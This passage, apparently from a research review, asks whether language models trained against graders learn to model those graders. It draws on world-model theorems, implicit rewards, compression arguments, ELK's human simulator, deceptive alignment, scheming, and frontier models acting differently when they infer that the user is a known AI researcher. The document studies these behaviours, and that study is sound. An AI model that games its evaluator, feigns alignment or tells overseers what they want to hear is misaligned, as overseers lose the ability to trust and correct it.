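$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.3 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.22 with goals of depth 11, 0.07 with depth 101, and 0.02 with depth 1,001. Greater depth can also make up for an agent's unreliability. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is still at most 0.065 at depth 1,001.

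The experiments tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. But agents that could handle deeper goals still gave more accurate world models, and the average error shrank at about the rate the formula predicts.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. For randomizing agents, the proof needs $\delta$ to be below one half. This makes sense because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing.

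Agents covered by the theorem of Richens and colleagues pass the outsider test in a strong form, since someone who sees only an agent's choices can recover how its environment works. They show that the policy encodes a world model, but note that the agent may not use it for planning. They also point out that activations determine actions, so the information must be somewhere in a capable agent's activations. But it may be spread across the agent's responses to many different goals, so a simple probe might not be able to read it from any one internal state. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an agent would pass the readout test or the intervention test.

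Richens and colleagues are wary of the intervention test. To assume in a proof that an agent will behave sensibly after someone alters its internal model comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model. That seems a fair objection to using the test as a premise, but an experimenter who alters a state and watches what happens isn't assuming the result.

The theorem's bound is also loose for rare events, which matters for graders. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may never need to learn such events. Suppose a grader approves a certain kind of wrong answer once in a thousand times. With $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 101, the permitted error is 0.0047, almost five times the probability of approval, so the agent could be very competent without having learned of this flaw.

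### One grade per answer

We can apply the theorem to a grader by treating the grader as part of the environment. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the next state is either "approved" or "rejected". A language model usually gets one reward per answer, so its goal is to reach "approved" on the next step.

Richens and colleagues have a separate theorem about myopic agents, which are optimal only for goals they must reach immediately after their first action. No bounds on the transition probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices. Suppose one grader approves 60% of flat answers and 50% of hedged ones, and another approves 99% and 1%. An optimal one-step policy answers flatly for both. An observer can tell which kind of answer is approved more often but can't bound either probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that a myopic agent doesn't need to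 learn a world model.

The general theorem doesn't show that a policy graded once per answer must model its grader, though the policy may still have a model it doesn't need. Treating each word of the answer as a separate action barely helps to show that a model is necessary. Every step but the last just adds a word to the text, with no uncertainty about the result, and the grader is involved only at the end.

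A coding agent that runs tests, reads the failures and tries again is closer to the theorem's setting, because its task has many steps and the test suite gives feedback along the way. But the theorem applies only to agents that are competent at a whole family of goals, including odd ones such as "submit this program ten times and have it pass at most three times", and training rewards only passing. A capable language model might follow the odd instructions too, and the theorem would then apply to it because of its general ability to follow instructions, not its success with the grader.

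### Reading the reward off the policy

Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, or reference policy. With this penalty, a policy that has had one grade per answer can still reveal how strongly the grader prefers one answer to another, as the toy policy did. The penalty keeps the policy from always choosing the top answer, so the probabilities it gives the answers reflect their scores.

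Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference policy, and let $b$ be the strength of the penalty (the $\beta$ of the toy policy). For each prompt, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - b \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)}$$

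where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y) = b \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + b \log Z(x)$$

If we put this expression for $r$ back into the quantity that training maximizes, it becomes

$$b \log Z(x) - b\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

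KL measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The policy does not affect the first term, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose there are two possible answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, the grader scores one a point higher than the other, and $b = 0.5$. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2$, or about 7.4, so the probabilities become about 88% and 12%. An observer who has both policies can work backward by taking the logarithm of the odds, which is 2, and multiplying it by $b$ to get the one-point difference. The observer can recover only this difference, not the scores themselves, because the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels.

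The trained policy thus passes the outsider test exactly, but so would a lookup table that listed every prompt and answer with the right probabilities. The identity concerns only a policy's output probabilities, so any mechanism that produces the same probabilities satisfies it. The identity also doesn't show that the policy passes the readout test, because one of Li and colleagues' checks excludes information that a probe could get from the output alone.

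The recovery also depends on training having reached the optimum. If the developer stops early, when the better answer has a probability of only 0.70, the same calculation gives a difference of 0.42 instead of 1. The formula also assigns some reward to any policy, including one produced by adding random noise to the weights. Virgo and colleagues similarly let an observer attribute beliefs to a doorstop. An observer can always describe a policy as optimal for some grader, but needs to know something about the training before concluding that the grader was real.

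### How the implicit reward generalizes

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) credit the identity to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). They tested how well the reward that a language model defines in this way, which they call an implicit reward model, extends to new answers. For comparison, they trained explicit reward models, which score an answer by applying a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

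In a small controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these answers perfectly. When they reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing. Training had raised the probability that the implicit models gave to the particular words in the preferred answers, partly by lowering the probability of other words with the same meaning.

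Their mathematical account of this assumes for simplicity that the internal representations stay fixed during training. An update to an explicit model carries over to a new answer to the extent that the new answer's representation resembles those of the training answers. With an implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the new answer and a training answer share particular words. If they don't, raising the score of one can lower the score of the other, even when their representations are similar.

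Razin and colleagues then used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two realistic sets of training data. The table gives the average share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
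| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worst when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar. One would expect this if they attached reward largely to particular phrasings, much like a lookup table. But after training on chat, they reached 72% on mathematics and code, beating the explicit models. A pure lookup table couldn't have scored that high, so some of what they learned must be more general.

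One possible explanation for the gap was that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues ruled this out with a puzzle about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks but couldn't produce any correct routes. A policy's probabilities can therefore contain accurate information about what a grader would accept even when the policy can't generate an acceptable answer.

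These experiments show that a reward difference on the training answers is weak evidence of a general model of the grader's preferences. The explicit models' success with reworded answers also suggests that the language models could represent agreement and disagreement internally, though their output probabilities made little use of that information. Because the experiments used preference pairs, they don't directly show what a policy learns from reinforcement learning against a grader.

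### What an agent has to remember

The result closest to a run-time model of the grader is in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers an agent that knows its goal but has to infer from what happens which version of the environment, or domain, it is in. The agent keeps a summary of its history in memory and chooses its actions using only this memory and the goal.

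Suppose that two domains have a state in common where they require different actions. If the agent's memory were the same in both domains when it got there, it would act the same way in both, and would be wrong in one of them. An agent that does well in both must therefore have different memories at that point. Yamin and colleagues put a number on how different. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most value the agent loses compared with a perfect one, $g$ the gap in value between right and wrong actions at the shared state, $\rho$ the minimum probability of reaching that state, and $\gamma^{t}$ the discount on rewards that far in the future. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the distributions of memory in the two domains, then

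$$\mathrm{TV}(M_1, M_2) \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_1} g} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_2} g}$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the agent always reaches the shared state, the discount is 0.9 in both domains, the gap is 1, and the agent loses at most 0.09, then the distance is at least 0.8. If the two domains were equally common, someone who saw the memory and knew both distributions could then guess the domain correctly at least 90% of the time.

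Yamin and colleagues tried this in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent is told whether to go to the upper or the lower end, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, below the 50% it would have got by picking an arm at random, because contradictory training often left it stuck at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded 75 to 88% of the time, and a memoryless agent whose input included whether the controls were swapped always succeeded.

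They also trained a linear probe to read the domain from the agents' internal states at the fork. On the first visit, the probe did no better than chance for any agent, since nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. After an agent had entered one arm and come back, the probe was right 97 to 100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without it.

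The theorem assumes that each goal has the same value in every domain, so it doesn't directly cover graders with different tastes. The earlier construction covers them by treating "approved" and "rejected" as states of the environment and always giving one point for reaching "approved". Two graders with opposite tastes are then two domains with different transitions. A policy that does nearly as well as possible with both graders must have different memories for them when it answers the same prompt.

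However, the policy must be able to tell the graders apart before it answers, perhaps from earlier feedback or something in the conversation. If it gets one attempt and no clues, it is like the agent on its first visit to the fork. No policy can do well with both graders in that case, so the theorem's condition fails. The theorem also implies nothing about a policy that has only ever had one grader, since there is no second domain to distinguish.

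Where the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that the agent's memory differs between graders and so carries information about which one is present, which is the main requirement of the readout test. It doesn't guarantee that a simple probe can find this information, though one did at the fork. The theorem also implies that if a researcher replaced the agent's whole memory at the shared state with one from the other domain, the agent would usually switch to the action that suits that domain, because it acts only on its memory and its goal. A full intervention test would also have to identify which part of the memory is responsible, which the theorem doesn't do.

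Nor does it require the memory to describe the grader. At the fork, a single bit for "normal" or "swapped" is enough, and a policy with two graders could likewise store a label for each and attach a fixed habit to it. Yamin and colleagues prove a further result under a stronger condition. If the memory is good enough to estimate how well each action would do on a rich set of extra goals, which test what each action leads to, then the local transition probabilities can be approximately reconstructed from it. In the grid, a decoder using the memory of one recurrent agent cut the error in predicting the next position at the fork from 46% to 17%. The equivalent for a grader would be a memory that could be used to predict the verdict on many different answers, including ones the policy would never give. Success alone requires only a label with a habit attached, which takes more memory to store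 as the number of graders and preferences grows.

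## The view that compression favors modeling the evaluator

Several researchers have argued that training will tend to produce models of the evaluator because, among policies that score well, it favors those with short descriptions. A list of habits grows as kinds of task are added, while a model of the evaluator takes up about the same space whether the policy uses it on ten kinds of task or ten thousand. With enough kinds of task, the list becomes longer than an evaluator model plus a procedure that searches for outputs the evaluator would score highly. Unlike the regulator theorems, which concern what success requires, this argument concerns which of many successful policies training is likely to find.

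"Short" here refers to description length, the number of bits needed to specify a policy. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most $2^k$ predictors can have a description length of $k$ bits or less, so short descriptions are scarce. A learner that strictly prefers short descriptions gives a policy of length $L$ a prior weight of $2^{-L}$, which doubles with each bit removed from the description.

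### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a habit takes 12 bits per task type, which is enough to name one of 500 task types and one of eight behaviors. A model of the evaluator takes 2,000 bits, and a search procedure that uses it takes 300. (All of these figures are made up.) For $n$ task types, the habits take $12n$ bits and the model with its search takes 2,300, so the two are equally long at $n = 2300/12$, or about 192 types. At 500 types the habits take 6,000 bits, and weighting by $2^{-L}$ favors the evaluator model by a factor of $2^{3700}$.

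Modeling the evaluator loses its advantage if the evaluator rewards the same things on every task. One list of general habits, perhaps 200 bits long, then covers all 500 types and is shorter than both alternatives. Most evaluators probably have general preferences with some exceptions. If each exception adds 12 bits to the list, the list stays shorter than the evaluator model until there are 175 exceptions.

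The network may also contain a model of people like the evaluator before this training starts, as a language model might if it was first trained on a lot of human writing. The policy then needs only a pointer to that model. If the pointer takes 50 bits, the total with the search is 350 bits.

| Case | Habits | Evaluator model and search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 task types | 1,200 bits | 2,300 bits |
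| 500 task types | 6,000 bits | 2,300 bits |
| 500 task types, one constant taste | 200 bits | 2,300 bits |
| 500 task types, model already present | 6,000 bits | 350 bits |

With the pointer, the break-even point falls to about 30 task types, or 13 exceptions to the general list. But 350 bits is still more than 200, so the list is shorter if the evaluator's taste is constant. The total falls to the 50-bit pointer only if the network can already search as well, and that is shorter than everything else in the table.

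### Storing an objective or pointing to it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the compression argument about optimizers, which it defines as systems that search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internally represented objective. In one example, a network must output a path through a single long, complicated maze. Listing every turn takes many bits, but a general procedure for finding paths through mazes is fairly short. If training favors short programs strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze even though it was trained on only one.

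They also give a toy model of why diverse tasks favor search. Training has a fixed amount of optimization $P$ to spend on $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Giving the policy the ability to do $x$ bits of search costs $f(x)$, and training spreads the rest evenly, so each situation gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The $x$ isn't divided by $N$ because the policy can direct all its search at its current situation. For example, if $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, the best choice with 20 situations is $x = 10$, and search barely helps, raising the total for each situation from 500 to 505. With 200 situations, the best choice is to devote everything to search, which doubles the total for each situation from 50 to 100.

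A search also needs an objective. According to Hubinger and colleagues, training can build its own objective into the system's goal, or the system can learn about the training objective from its inputs and represent it as a fact about the world. In the second case, the system's goal can point to that fact, or the system can satisfy the objective as a means to some other goal, which they call deceptive alignment. Both of these designs may have shorter descriptions than a built-in goal, because the system can look up part of the objective each time it runs. For a coding policy, the instruction "find out what the tests check and satisfy it" stays short even if the tests are long.

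Hubinger and colleagues themselves raise a complication. If many goals lead to equally good scores in training, some are probably shorter to describe than the real objective. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but people mostly care about things like food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also couldn't observe DNA, so they would have needed an inborn model of it, while food and pain are directly related to what the senses provide. A grader that leaves no trace in the prompt is harder to model for the same reason, and "sound confident" may be a much simpler proxy for its approval.

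### Predicting what a person would say

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) developed a version of the argument about human evaluators in several posts in 2021. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines training a system to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. The developers want a policy that reports what the system has worked out. Training could instead produce what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which games the loss function, for example by predicting what a person would answer. Both policies do well in training, but they give different answers to questions that people would get wrong.

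*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* compares the lengths of an honest policy and an instrumental policy, which predicts what people would answer. Suppose a system is shown several days of video and asked what will happen to a woman named Alice. Either policy needs a model of the world. If that model is good enough, it already covers the people who write the training answers, so the instrumental policy only has to point to the part that represents what they will write. The honest policy has to specify how to translate the world model into natural language. Christiano's invented figures are a trillion bits for the world model, 10,000 for the translation and 1,000 for the pointer, which makes the instrumental policy 9,000 bits shorter. The instrumental policy also matches the training answers better whenever the people make a mistake, because it reproduces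 the mistake.

Here, the alternative to modeling the evaluator is honest reporting, rather than the list of habits in the earlier example. Modeling the evaluator brings a saving for the same reason as before, because the evaluator is part of a world that the system has to model anyway.

Christiano tried to remove the advantage by having training first specify both policies and half of the world model, then fill in the other half on the condition that the two policies agree. Very few models of people would make them agree, so the condition carries a lot of information about people, ideally enough to offset the 10,000 bits that the translation added. The total description length would then equal that of the instrumental policy alone. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, found several ways a bad policy could still be shorter under this proposal.

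Hubinger also asked whether the advantage exists at all. Let $K(f \mid W)$ be the number of bits needed to specify a policy $f$ for answering questions once the world model $W$ is available. Without $W$, the honest policy clearly takes more bits to specify than the mimic. But a world model that includes people should already contain a great deal about natural language, which the honest policy could reuse, so $K(f_{\text{honest}} \mid W)$ might be no larger than $K(f_{\text{mimic}} \mid W)$. Hubinger thought this very plausible. The argument could fail if the world model represents people as masses of neurons, from which information about language is hard to extract, or if it represents their reasoning with its errors included, which the honest policy would then copy.

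*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the human-predicting policy the human simulator. In its scenario, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. A second component, the reporter, answers questions about what is actually happening, and people train it on cases simple enough for them to judge. The reporter could be a direct translator, which reads the answer off the predictor's internal state, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

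A penalty on description length could favor either reporter. Christiano and colleagues assume that the human simulator has to specify a person's entire picture of the world and how to draw inferences in it, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. With a small predictor, the translator may well be shorter. But the translator can keep growing as the predictor gets bigger and its concepts become less like human ones, while the simulator's length doesn't depend on the predictor, so past some predictor size the simulator is shorter.

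The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Some involved compressing the predictor's state to discard whatever reveals what a person will believe. *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the compressor simulates a person so that it can discard everything in the state that would be meaningless to that person. ARC wasn't sure that such a compressor is computationally feasible.

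### Situations that no habit covers

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* argues for a similar conclusion, mainly from performance. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks with human ratings, and expects Alex to learn to do whatever people will rate highly, which Cotra calls playing the training game. In the *Appendices*, on Cold Takes, Cotra allows that simple heuristics may be good enough for a narrow set of tasks. But when the tasks are very diverse and include many tricky episodes, Alex is less likely to be able to memorize heuristics for every case. Working out how to get the most reward in the current episode then probably works better, with an advantage that grows the more often Alex meets something new.

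This reason for modeling the evaluator doesn't depend on any preference for short policies, only on habits failing to cover new tasks.

Some researchers have proposed using raters with very different knowledge and opinions, so that their biases cancel out. Cotra expects this to make Alex less certain about who is rating it, and so often less manipulative, but also to reward Alex for picking up cues about the rater's politics, knowledge and biases. Varying the raters would then make it more useful to model them. Cotra also mentions tactics that work on almost everyone, such as flattery, but a policy can flatter everyone without modeling any particular rater.

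Cotra would count it as evidence against the argument if researchers could correctly predict, many times and in different domains, how training falls short of the best-scoring policy. For example, they might show that a pretrained model can recognize red, describe a training procedure that rewards using that ability, and correctly predict that the trained model will approach purple objects instead. Without many such successes, Cotra assumes training will get close to the best-scoring policy. That seems a reasonable default where modeling the evaluator would raise the score, but it gives no reason to expect an evaluator model where a simple habit already earns the maximum score.

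### Whether training favors short policies

Gradient descent adjusts a network's existing parameters in whatever direction improves the score, without comparing programs by length. One standard measure of description length, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* also describes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. By that measure, every policy a given network can learn has the same length. Capacity is not much of a constraint either, because a network with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, so a saving of 3,700 bits is negligible.

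Any preference for short policies therefore has to come from how training works, and there is decent evidence of one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes work finding that common network designs and starting points are heavily skewed toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose study it covers, found that the probability of a random network computing a given function can fall roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, much like the $2^{-L}$ weighting. The skew weakened when they changed the setup toward what they call chaotic behavior. Developers also commonly penalize large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that minimizing the size of the weights is already a very strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. It also notes that the theory behind such results is limited because simplicity depends on the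 programming language, and one can choose a language that makes almost anything count as simple on finite data.

Many explanations of why large networks generalize so well appeal to a preference for simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys these explanations and finds that they lack a proof connecting simplicity to generalization. Classical learning theory has such a proof, but for simplicity defined over whole classes of models, while the newer explanations define it for individual models. The fact that networks generalize is therefore only indirect evidence that training favors short policies.

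Even a strong preference for simple functions might not favor an evaluator model. A function is defined by its output for every possible input. If a list of habits and an evaluator model gave identical outputs on all inputs, they would be the same function, and the preference couldn't favor either one. It can favor the evaluator model only if the two behave differently somewhere outside the training data. A penalty on the weights is more relevant because it applies to the mechanism that computes the function.

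Results about random networks may not carry over to a policy trained from a pretrained language model. Christiano suggests thinking of gradient descent as if it penalized distance from the initial weights. On that view, only the length of the change counts, and anything already in the network adds nothing to it. This makes the 50-bit pointer more realistic than the 2,000-bit model. But pretraining also leaves a network with tendencies, such as overconfidence, and strengthening one of those may take an even smaller change.

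### The cost of running the model

Description length doesn't measure how long a policy takes to run. A policy that models the evaluator needs inference and search on every input, which takes longer than applying a habit. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on length to favor internal search and a penalty on running time to discourage it. They also think a built-in goal is the fastest design, because the system spends no time working out the objective.

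Belrose and Pope (2024) raise a similar objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They discuss systems with a separate slot for goals, but an evaluator model feeding a general search is the same kind of design. Such a system has to carry information that the current task doesn't need and gives up shortcuts that would work for that task alone. In practice, they say, training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning are hard to implement.

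This objection applies more strongly to a network that has to answer in one pass than to one that can save intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues note that memory reduces the implicit penalty on running time, because it lets a system spread its computation over many steps. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering has this kind of memory, and can reason for thousands of words about what a grader might want. Unless developers penalize long reasoning, the extra computation lowers its reward little or not at all.

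Modeling the evaluator may even take less time than reporting honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can predict what a person will believe before working out whether the theft will happen. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could stop there and say that the diamond is safe.

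### Habits that form first

Hubinger and colleagues use "reachability" to mean how hard it is for training to find a given policy. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it needs a path along which the score keeps roughly improving. A habit improves the score as soon as it appears, but a partial model of the evaluator may not improve it until the system has a search process that uses the model. That search is useless until it has an objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect parts that depend on few others to develop first, and infer that a system will probably become good at pursuing proxies before it represents the real objective, if it ever does.

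Early habits can also leave little reward for an evaluator model to add. If habits already win approval for 95 answers in 100, the model can only help with the other five. Developers often compute $\Psi$, which scales each update, by subtracting the average reward for a prompt from an answer's reward. When every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, $\Psi$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however long its list of habits is. Any remaining pressure to shorten the list has to come from something like a penalty on the weights, which is usually weak.

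However, training may produce a model of the evaluator more easily than this suggests. Hubinger and colleagues point out that small pieces of information about the objective can each help a little, for example by improving the system's guesses about which tasks to expect, and training can add them one at a time. Habits are also not always hard to replace. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites work by Langosco and colleagues (2023) on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The trained policy learned to go right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix this. A few failures can therefore be enough to replace a habit, although the replacement here was a better rule for the task, not a model of whoever set the reward.

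### The dispute over counting arguments

Belrose and Pope mainly criticize an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith argued in the report they criticize that a schemer could have almost any goal and still get high reward, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one. On this argument, there are more possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument, which is that we should expect an X if there are many more Xs than Ys and no strong reason to expect a Y.

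Belrose and Pope respond that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all of the others wrong, yet the network generalized. Networks can also fail to generalize. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that the error is treating every possible outcome as equally likely.

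They also object to simplicity arguments. If a "simple" policy is one that has a short description in a language that gives short codes to likely policies, then calling a policy simple just repeats that it is likely. If "simple" means something else, someone has to show that training favors simplicity in that sense. They say that networks are known to favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, and that this counts against a system that switches behavior on a subtle cue. The same tendency would count against an evaluator model that changes its answers because of one word about who is grading, but not against one that gives similar answers to similar graders.

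Several commenters replied that counting and simplicity are the same argument. A short specification leaves many parameters free, so more settings of the network implement it. If one counts parameter settings, simple functions dominate, and the argument correctly predicts that networks generalize. Another commenter wasn't persuaded that counting still adds anything at that point. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about a coin's bias is wrong, but one can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

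The case for evaluator models mostly avoids the first complaint, because it compares the lengths of particular policies and doesn't treat all policies as equally likely. The addition experiment mildly supports it. Each answer is one of 19,999 possible sums and takes about 14.3 bits to store, so a table of the 992 training answers would take roughly 14,200 bits. The network learned something that worked on problems outside the table, as one would expect if training favors compact rules over long lists. But for a policy scored by a grader, the compact rule may be "always sound confident" rather than a model of the grader. The complaint about the meaning of "simple" is harder to answer. Nobody has measured how many bits a real network needs for an evaluator model, and the conclusion can change with that number, as it did between 2,000 and 50 bits.

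### Hiding information about humans

If training favors an evaluator model because it takes few bits to specify, developers could try to make it take more. Christiano considers this in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) and connects it to Kumar and Garrabrant's case for systems without human models. A system that knows little about people, or about details of its own training, can't easily predict what a person would say, and might answer honestly instead. In the example with invented numbers, hiding the information would remove the 50-bit pointer, so the system would again need 2,000 bits to build a model from scratch.

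Christiano thinks it probably isn't a good solution. Some information about people would leak in anyway, because the things they make reveal which concepts come naturally to them. The training answers are another source. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), Christiano describes an idealized person who sees the observations $\omega$, works out how likely each state of the world $s$ is, and answers the question $q$ accordingly:

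$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\bigl(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\bigr)$$

Here $O(s)$ is what someone would observe if the world were in state $s$. A system trained on enough questions and answers can infer that person's picture of the world, even if it has never seen anything else about people. Christiano also distrusts any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system, and prefers methods that would work even if the system has a good model of both people and its training. There is little left to hide from language models, since their pretraining text is full of people explaining what they like, how they grade and what persuades them.

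## The view that training reuses a model learned from text

A language model learns from text that includes marking schemes, teachers' complaints about essays, instructions for raters and papers about reward models before it is trained against a grader. On the fourth view, it therefore already has concepts of graders and what they reward, and training only has to connect those concepts to its behavior. In the compression argument, this connection is a pointer that takes little information to encode.

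Suppose a model samples many answers to a question, and some are unhedged partly because the model associates this kind of question with an examiner who marks down hedging. If the grader rewards unhedged answers, training will also strengthen that association, which Turner's essay on reward allows for.

If this view is right, the model had already learned a representation of the grader from text, and optimization instilled only the use of it. This can be tested against the alternative that training instilled separate habits. If the model's behavior now depends on its concept of the grader, it should also start doing other things it has learned that graders like, even if it was never rewarded for them. A model with separate habits will show only the ones that training rewarded.

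### Models of the user

Language models represent the people they talk to even without being trained to deceive anyone. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, showed this for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. They used language models to role-play 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained linear probes to read each attribute from LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations. On new conversations, the best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time. For these probes, the researchers added the start of a sentence guessing the attribute, which prompts the model to work it out. Other probes, which read the end of the user's own message, were right 91 to 96% of the time.

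Chen and colleagues then pushed the activations along the directions of this second set of probes while the model answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 compared the answers for opposite settings, such as high and low status, and correctly matched each one to its setting for 93 to 100% of the questions. When one user asked about getting to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

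Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied three newer models, using 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They ran two frozen copies of each model. The first copy read a conversation, and a matrix $A$ compressed its activation $h_1$ into a list of 128 numbers, $v$. A second matrix $B$ converted $v$ into a change to the activation $h_2$ of the other copy, which saw only a multiple-choice question about the user:

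$$v = A h_1 \qquad\qquad h_2' = h_2 + B v$$

They adjusted $A$ and $B$ until the second copy answered as the model would have after reading the conversation. To change how the model classified a user, they took the average $v$ for users it classified as female, subtracted the average for users it classified as male, and added the difference through $B$. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped 78% of the answers about the user. The same procedure on raw activations flipped 21%, and a random change flipped 13%. The comparison with raw activations slightly favors edits through $B$, because the researchers fitted $B$ to the same kind of question they used in the test. The edits also changed 37% of the answers about the user's other attributes.

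In their tests, probes trained on prompts that open with an explicit cue about the user scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. This casts some doubt on older designs, and Chen and colleagues' use of role-played users may have the same problem to some extent.

Besides age and gender, Holmov and colleagues covered traits closer to a rater's taste: what kind of evidence a user prefers, and whether the user wants the truth or just confirmation. A rater reads an answer from the same position as a user, so a model that represents what a particular user likes already has much of what it needs to represent what a rater likes.

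Neither study shows where the representations came from. All four models had already been trained as chat assistants, and neither group tested a model that had only been pretrained. The chat training could have created the user representations that, on this view, come from text.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues offer better evidence on that point in *User awareness in frontier models* (2026). They report that frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher or works for certain AI organizations. The models can report lower confidence about their own behavior, show less suspicion of potentially harmful requests, and reason more often, though the effects vary by model and by person. A model presumably learned who these people are from text, since it would hardly learn this from a grader's scores.

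Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an apparent case of accidental reuse. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. NLA descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was, for example, Russian. This led the researchers to training examples that wrongly paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. Nothing in those examples explains why the reply isn't in English, but a guess about the user's first language would. The model could apparently already make such guesses, and training on the examples seems to have taught it to act on them.

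### Teaching a model about its grader

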